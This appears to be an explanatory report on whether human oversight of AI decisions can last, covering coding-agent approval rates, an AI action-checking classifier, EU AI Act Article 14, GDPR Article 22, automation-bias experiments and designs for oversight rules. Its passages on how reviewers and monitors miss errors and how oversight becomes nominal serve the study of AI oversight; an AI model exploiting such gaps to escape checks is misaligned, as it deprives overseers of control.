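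Users seem to keep most control over what the agent is supposed to do. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An AI model classified the decisions, so the percentages are approximate. People who knew more about the task also delegated more of it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice.

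Since 14 August 2026, manual approval of each action has no longer been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several Anthropic plans. Another AI system checks the actions instead and blocks those it classifies as risky. In Anthropic's study, this system stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. Users can switch back to manual approval, whereas elevator passengers had no such choice when a building dismissed its operators. But many people never change a default, so the share of sessions without manual approval is now a less reliable measure of what users want.

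### Users and people subject to decisions

A developer who stops approving each action an AI agent takes saves time, usually sees the result and can often undo it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its API were irreversible. When an employer removes the human from hiring, a job applicant gets none of these benefits. The employer saves the time, and the applicant may never learn why the system rejected them. Developers' willingness to skip approvals is therefore little evidence that job applicants will stop wanting a human involved.

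The same person can choose to consult AI and also be subject to its decisions. In a January survey by Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), 62% of participants used AI to help understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek medical care, and 25% used it to compare treatments or help choose one. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer and see a doctor, but a patient has no such choice when an AI system places them low on a waiting list. In the Rutgers survey, very few people would let AI decide such priorities without supervision.

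Convenience and choice don't explain all of the demand for a human. In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 Americans what they would let AI do without human review. They definitely would not let it decide whether they got a job (55%), drive them and their family on the highway (57%), or fly their plane (65%). Passengers could gain from cheaper travel, but a mistake could kill them. People were more willing to let AI negotiate a major purchase, where they would benefit from a good price and a mistake would cost only money, but only 28% said they definitely or probably would.

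People who use AI every day are much more willing to let it make decisions about them. In the same survey, 59% of workers who used it at least daily would let it evaluate their job performance, compared with 8% of workers who never used it. Self-selection may explain some of that gap, as with robotaxi riders. Daily use also does not seem to remove concern. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults.

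## Whether legal oversight requirements for AI can last

The European Union's main requirement for human oversight of AI was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law postponed it by 16 months. Surveys in Switzerland and the United States give no sign that people wanted less oversight, so a requirement can evidently weaken without a fall in public demand for it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

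Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

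Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each decision or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Its strictest rule applies to AI that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this check for police, border and asylum authorities.

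Cars, trains and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. Most of the historical evidence about human operators therefore comes from machines outside its scope.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the wording of Article 14.

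Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it affects them significantly. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off on the score.

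In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may automate decisions. The change would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The EU's data protection regulators, EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked for the change to be clarified. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that they wanted to keep Article 22's prohibition in principle.

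The proposal has met resistance. An early draft by the member states appeared to drop the change, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A European Parliament draft in June 2026 largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier version, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their position in October, but negotiations cannot start until Parliament agrees its own. The original Article 22 therefore still applies.

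Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The tight restrictions on automated decisions now cover only those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For most other significant decisions, an organisation can rely on automation if it informs people, lets them contest the decision and provides human intervention on request. In many cases, the human role has moved from making the decision to reviewing complaints about it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, job applicants valued an appeal to a human only about half as much as having a human decide.

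The United States and China have made statements about human control of AI but have not published an agreement. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement. Without a text, it is unclear whether "involved" means that a person must approve each attack or only know about it.

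### Repeal, exceptions and nominal oversight

An oversight requirement can fail in three ways. Lawmakers can repeal it, or they can narrow it with exceptions. It can also stay in force while the oversight becomes nominal, meaning that the human overseer approves almost everything or cannot intervene effectively.

Of the ways a legal oversight requirement could end, repeal is the easiest to notice and therefore to oppose. Governor Corzine dropped even a trial of self-service petrol in New Jersey after complaints. Britain's change to Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which covers automated decisions, comes closest to a repeal, but it kept a right to human intervention.

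Exceptions attract less attention. The EU's 2026 amendments contain several that could affect oversight.

| Subject | What changed | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Systems already on the market | Exempt from the high-risk rules | Ends if the design changes significantly; systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 |
| AI in some regulated products | The Commission can limit requirements, including Article 14 | Product law must protect people at least as well |
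| Safety components | AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts | Still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety |
| Machinery | Moves from the AI Act's main rules to machinery law | Machinery law must reflect the AI Act's requirements by August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers must support it but need not guarantee any level | The duty to support it remains |

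The exemption for existing systems could be the largest. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting Article 14. But companies update AI products often, so many products may lose the exemption within a few years, depending largely on what regulators count as a significant change.

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* includes lifts among the products whose own safety laws could partly replace the AI Act's rules. This need not make these products less safe, since the Commission may limit a requirement only where the other law gives equivalent protection, but it makes the rules harder for the public to understand. Oregon allowed exceptions to its general ban on self-service petrol before ending it, though one state is little evidence that exceptions usually lead to repeal.

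### How often reviewers catch errors

Human oversight can become nominal without any change in the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Green argued that such policies can do harm, because a government can cite the human overseer to justify using a flawed algorithm. He proposed that, before using a system, agencies provide evidence that their staff can oversee it and let the public review that evidence.

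Experiments since then mostly support the first part of Green's argument. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

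Hiring shows a similar problem. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without AI recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they followed its preference in up to 90% of cases. An employer that left the final decision to a person would therefore still have kept most of the AI's bias.

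In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions were far more common than they would be with a good system. Rare errors are probably harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If reviewers of AI decisions behave similarly, they will become less attentive as the AI improves.

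Reviewers may also have too little time. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better software, so they don't measure how many errors participants caught.

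Faas and colleagues also describe Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 mainly covers power and knowledge. A bored reviewer with 15 seconds per decision could still miss most errors, even with a stop button and full training.

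From 2014, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could overrule it, but the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The algorithm may often have been right, so the low rate doesn't prove that staff were careless. Someone would have had to recheck a random sample of cases to find out.

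Regulators face the same difficulty with Article 14, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how they might address it. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but a better test would insert known errors into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch. Airports already do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Anthropic's study of coding agents used a similar method, and most testers failed.

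A reviewer who catches few errors can still take the blame for the ones they miss. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the human operator protects the technology and the company behind it instead of a driver. One of its examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected, although years of automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

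The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona also fits this pattern to some extent. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone and deserved some of the blame. But federal investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. People who want an operator so that somebody is responsible may therefore get someone to punish but little protection.

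### The argument from past automation

Someone who expects AI oversight laws to weaken could argue as follows:

1. When machines replaced human operators in the past, people wanted the operators kept at first but stopped caring as they got used to the machines.
2. People will get used to AI in the same way.
3. Laws that require a person last only as long as the public wants them.
4. Laws requiring human oversight of AI will therefore weaken.

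The first premise, that demand for human operators fades as automation becomes normal, is true of some machines. Hardly anyone now wants an operator in an ordinary office elevator, and opposition to robotaxis in San Francisco has fallen sharply. But New Jersey drivers still prefer petrol attendants after more than 70 years, and fear of self-driving cars among Americans with an opinion was about the same in 2025 as in 2017. Past automation therefore shows only that demand sometimes fades, which is too weak to support the argument.

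The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Experienced users of coding agents approve fewer actions by hand, which supports it. But people subject to AI decisions have less reason to give up a human reviewer, and in Switzerland demand for human-only decisions rose as AI became familiar, at least until 2023.

The third premise is the weakest. Locomotive firemen kept their jobs on diesels for a generation because of a labour agreement, and there is no sign that the public cared. A law can also outlive the opinion that produced it if it is hard to reopen or if an organised group defends it. Laws can be delayed for reasons other than public opinion too, as when the EU postponed Article 14 because standards were late.

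So the argument doesn't prove its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right. Even without a change in public opinion, laws on AI oversight could weaken because they cost companies money, because regulators are unprepared or because reviewers stop paying attention. Public demand might even make this inattention harder to notice, since nominal oversight seems to satisfy many people.

### Rare, shared and hidden failures

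Another objection is that a good everyday record may be weaker evidence of reliability for AI than it was for elevators. If a system makes a million independent decisions without a certain kind of failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. But decisions made by copies of the same AI system are not independent, because the copies may all fail together in a situation that is new to all of them.

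During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, for example, large numbers of Waymo's cars stalled, even though the fleet had driven many millions of miles. For this kind of failure, the relevant number is how many large blackouts the fleet has been through, not its mileage. At the same level of confidence, a fleet that had coped with five blackouts in a row could still have up to a 45% chance of failing in the next one.

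Shared errors can also make a qualified person more likely to be rejected by every employer. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about 1 in 10 million. If they all use the same AI system and it treats the person's application the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 5. Human reviewers would help only if they were willing to disagree with the AI, and many participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were not.

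Some failures are also hard to see. Passengers notice when an elevator stops between floors, but a rejected job applicant seldom learns whether the screening system made a mistake. The employer doesn't find out either, because it never sees how well the rejected person would have worked. Complaints may therefore stay rare even if errors are common, and people may get used to a system that works worse than they think.

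These points are reasons for more caution about AI, but they don't show that human oversight is the right precaution. A person who checks decisions one at a time can't easily notice that ten employers have made the same mistake. Testing the system before an update, or limiting how many employers can depend on one model, might work better.

### When removing the person is right

If a machine is safer without an operator, keeping the operator harms people. If a rule raised robotaxi fares enough that passengers travelled a million more miles in ordinary cars, it would cause about one extra injury crash at the rates the insurance institute found in San Francisco. Politicians can easily ignore this harm because the victims would not know that the rule had contributed to it.

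A human can also make a good system's decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people, but the combination tended to outperform both when the people were better.

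*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), a field study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, examined 15 companies that had introduced a test to rank applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Workers left sooner when they were hired by managers who overruled the ranking more often. A law encouraging managers to use their own judgement would have made these hiring decisions worse, at least by that measure.

Even a reviewer who does no harm becomes less useful as the AI system improves. Wolfe and colleagues also found that people missed 16% of targets when one picture in ten contained a target. At that rate, if an AI system makes 10 errors in 100 decisions, a reviewer catches 8.4 of the errors. If the system improves to one error in 100 and the reviewer misses 30%, the reviewer catches only 0.7. Fewer errors get through (0.3 instead of 1.6), but each error the reviewer catches costs 12 times as much to find. The company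 might prevent more harm by spending the money on testing.

Defenders of oversight can accept all of this and still ask how anyone knows the machine is safer. Crashes per mile are a reasonable measure for a robotaxi, though they leave out events too rare to have happened yet. Parole and hiring have no comparable measure, because nobody observes what a prisoner denied parole would have done or how a rejected applicant would have performed. People may also value a hearing from another person for its own sake, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest. The case for removing human oversight is therefore strongest where errors are frequent enough to measure and visible to outsiders, and where the people affected want a good outcome more than a hearing.

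### Designs for lasting rules

The simplest design is a fixed rule that a person must be present. The requirement for two airline pilots is the best example, since it has lasted about 60 years and an inspector can check it by counting. But a fixed rule can outlast its purpose. In 1865 Britain required someone to walk ahead of every steam-powered road vehicle, at first with a red flag. Parliament meant the rule for heavy traction engines, but it also held back light motor cars until they were exempted in 1896. With AI, an inspector also can't tell from counting people whether they catch errors.

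A law could instead say in advance what evidence would justify relaxing it. Aviation regulators did this for twin-engine airliners. They once kept most of them within an hour of an airport, then from 1985 let airlines fly them further if their engines met published reliability targets. For the longest flights allowed in the late 1980s, the target was about one engine shutdown per 50,000 hours. In its study of single-pilot cruising, EASA similarly looked for evidence of equal safety.

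No operator requirement in the historical record had a numerical target that companies later met, so the support for this design comes from a related problem. The design also requires a measurable outcome. A regulator could set a target crash rate for robotaxis fairly easily, but would struggle to set a target rate of wrongful rejections for hiring software. One option is to have people assess a random sample of applications without seeing the AI's recommendation.

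Evidence-based rules need data that companies do not control. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other robotaxi companies report crashes but don't publish their mileage. A good reporting rule would require both. Aviation has the longest experience with collecting safety data. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about mistakes and near misses, so regulators can learn about dangers before an accident. There is less support for relying on reports in areas such as hiring, where the victim cannot see the error.

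A right of appeal brings in a human reviewer when somebody already suspects a mistake. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that work on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses an AI system, and that the person subject to the decision also needs room to question it. An appeal gives that person some room to do so. It may also be easier for reviewers to stay alert when they handle appeals, because errors are more common among appeals than among all decisions. If 1% of decisions are wrong and the people affected by those errors are ten times as likely to appeal as everyone else, about 9% of appeals will involve an error.

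This design has some historical support. New York tenants who objected to losing their elevator operators at least got doormen and cameras, and English rail passengers saved their ticket offices through a public consultation. But they objected as groups to a general plan, and rejected job applicants rarely know each other. Appeals also can't help when the decision is irreversible, such as a military strike, or when people never learn that a machine made it.

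Expiry dates have the least support. A rule with an expiry date ends unless lawmakers renew it, which forces them to look at new evidence. Budapest's metro kept attendants on the trains of its new Line 4 for only the first year, but none of the operator laws in the historical cases had an expiry date. In those cases, the side that needed new legislation usually lost. This suggests that an expiry date could end human oversight even if the evidence still favoured it, because its supporters would need new legislation to keep it. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting a review date instead and keeping the rule in force until an independent body has published its findings and the legislature has voted on them.
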